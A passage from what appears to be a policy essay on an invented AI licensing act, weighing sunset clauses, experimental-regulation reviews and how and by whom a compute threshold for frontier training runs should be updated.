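On these numbers, the compulsory vote is better than the ordinary sunset once *L* passes 2.5 times *P*, although the sunset is still better than nothing up to 3.3 times. Above about 13 times *P*, a permanent law is best. Someone who thinks one unlicensed training run could kill millions will probably be in that last range and has no reason to accept a device that can end the licence by itself. They could still accept the trigger and the register, which don't end the licence by themselves.

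### Advice on temporary and experimental laws

Gersen recommends a presumption in favour of temporary laws for new risks, partly because the first decision about them is uncertain. But under the formula, uncertainty alone isn't enough to justify a sunset clause. If *p* is 0.5, meaning a legislator has no idea whether the control will be needed, the clause still fails once *L* is more than five times *P*.

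Gersen also notes that legislators may find it harder than start-up investors to specify milestones in advance. The invented trigger has this weakness, since its drafters would have to choose tests in 2027 for models that nobody had built.

Experimental rules apply a different law to some people or places for a limited time to see whether it works. In *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (2021), Sofia Ranchordás, a professor of public law, says the statute behind such a rule should normally state the experiment's objectives, duration and evaluation criteria. The invented act has an end date and a set of tests but doesn't state its purpose, so Congress could argue in 2030 about what the licence was for.

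Ranchordás lists politicisation, early termination and poor evaluation among the common failings of these experiments. Evaluation is a serious problem for an AI licence, because a national licence would cover every run above the line and leave no comparison group. By contrast, in one of Ranchordás's examples, a higher speed limit on some motorways, officials can compare those motorways with ones that kept the old limit. After three years without a disaster, supporters could say that the licence had worked and opponents that there had been no danger, and the evidence would fit both claims. The panel could compare security breaches and other incidents at runs just above and just below the line. This comparison would be imperfect, because developers choose which side of the line to be on, but it would be better than relying on a disaster for evidence.

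The Westminster Foundation for Democracy treats reviews as central to whether sunset clauses work, in a study of emergency laws that drew on the pandemic. This supports requiring the panel to report before Congress votes. Without a review, Congress would make the 2027 decision again with little new information.

Businesses may object that end dates make planning harder. Ranchordás's *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (2015) argues that laws may need some temporary uncertainty to keep up with society and so provide certainty in the long run. The Cato Institute objects that the June draft of the Great American AI Act would build a system of testing and auditing and then, unless Congress acted, take most of it apart three years later. Putting the end date only on the licence requirement would avoid much of this waste. The panel could continue its tests after a lapse, and Congress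 could restore the licence quickly if the results got worse, which would also reduce *L*.

### Advice on updating the threshold

There is wide agreement that a threshold in an AI law has to be able to change, but not about the direction of change. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends thresholds that governments can readily update "to avoid ossification", and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says the same of any threshold that decides who needs an audit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* expects the 10²⁶ threshold to rise over time so that it covers only a few frontier systems, whereas the invented trigger is partly meant to lower it.

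Legislators also disagree about who should change the threshold. The European Commission can amend its threshold itself, while California's law requires only a reassessment, as the Center for Data Innovation notes. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but Congress would have to pass a joint resolution before it took effect. The June draft would have called for recommendations on the definitions every year from 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

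The invented act leaves it to Congress to change the compute threshold, which is its weakest feature when models below the threshold become dangerous. A deadlocked Congress could vote on time, as the trigger requires, and still fail to agree on a new threshold. Arnold and Bernardo explain that legislators hesitate to give the job to an agency because they fear sudden changes, officials who extend the law far beyond its purpose, and agencies that lack the expertise. To address these fears, Arnold and Bernardo propose predictable reviews, a competent updater and limits on how far an update can go.

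The act could follow that advice by letting the Office, once the trigger fires, lower the line for one year to no less than 10²⁵. The old line would then return unless Congress confirmed the new one. The Institute for Law & AI article notes that Congress can authorise an agency to issue a rule first and take public comments afterwards, which would save time. It also cites a survey in which federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when the law set a clear interval for doing so. This supports the panel's fixed timetable of tests each January and July.

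The new line should apply only to runs that start after the Office announces it, so that a company in the middle of a lawful run doesn't need a licence to finish. But a long notice period would leave the line out of date by the time it took effect. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it falls by about 40 per cent during the 180 days that the FRONTIER Act requires before a new threshold takes effect.
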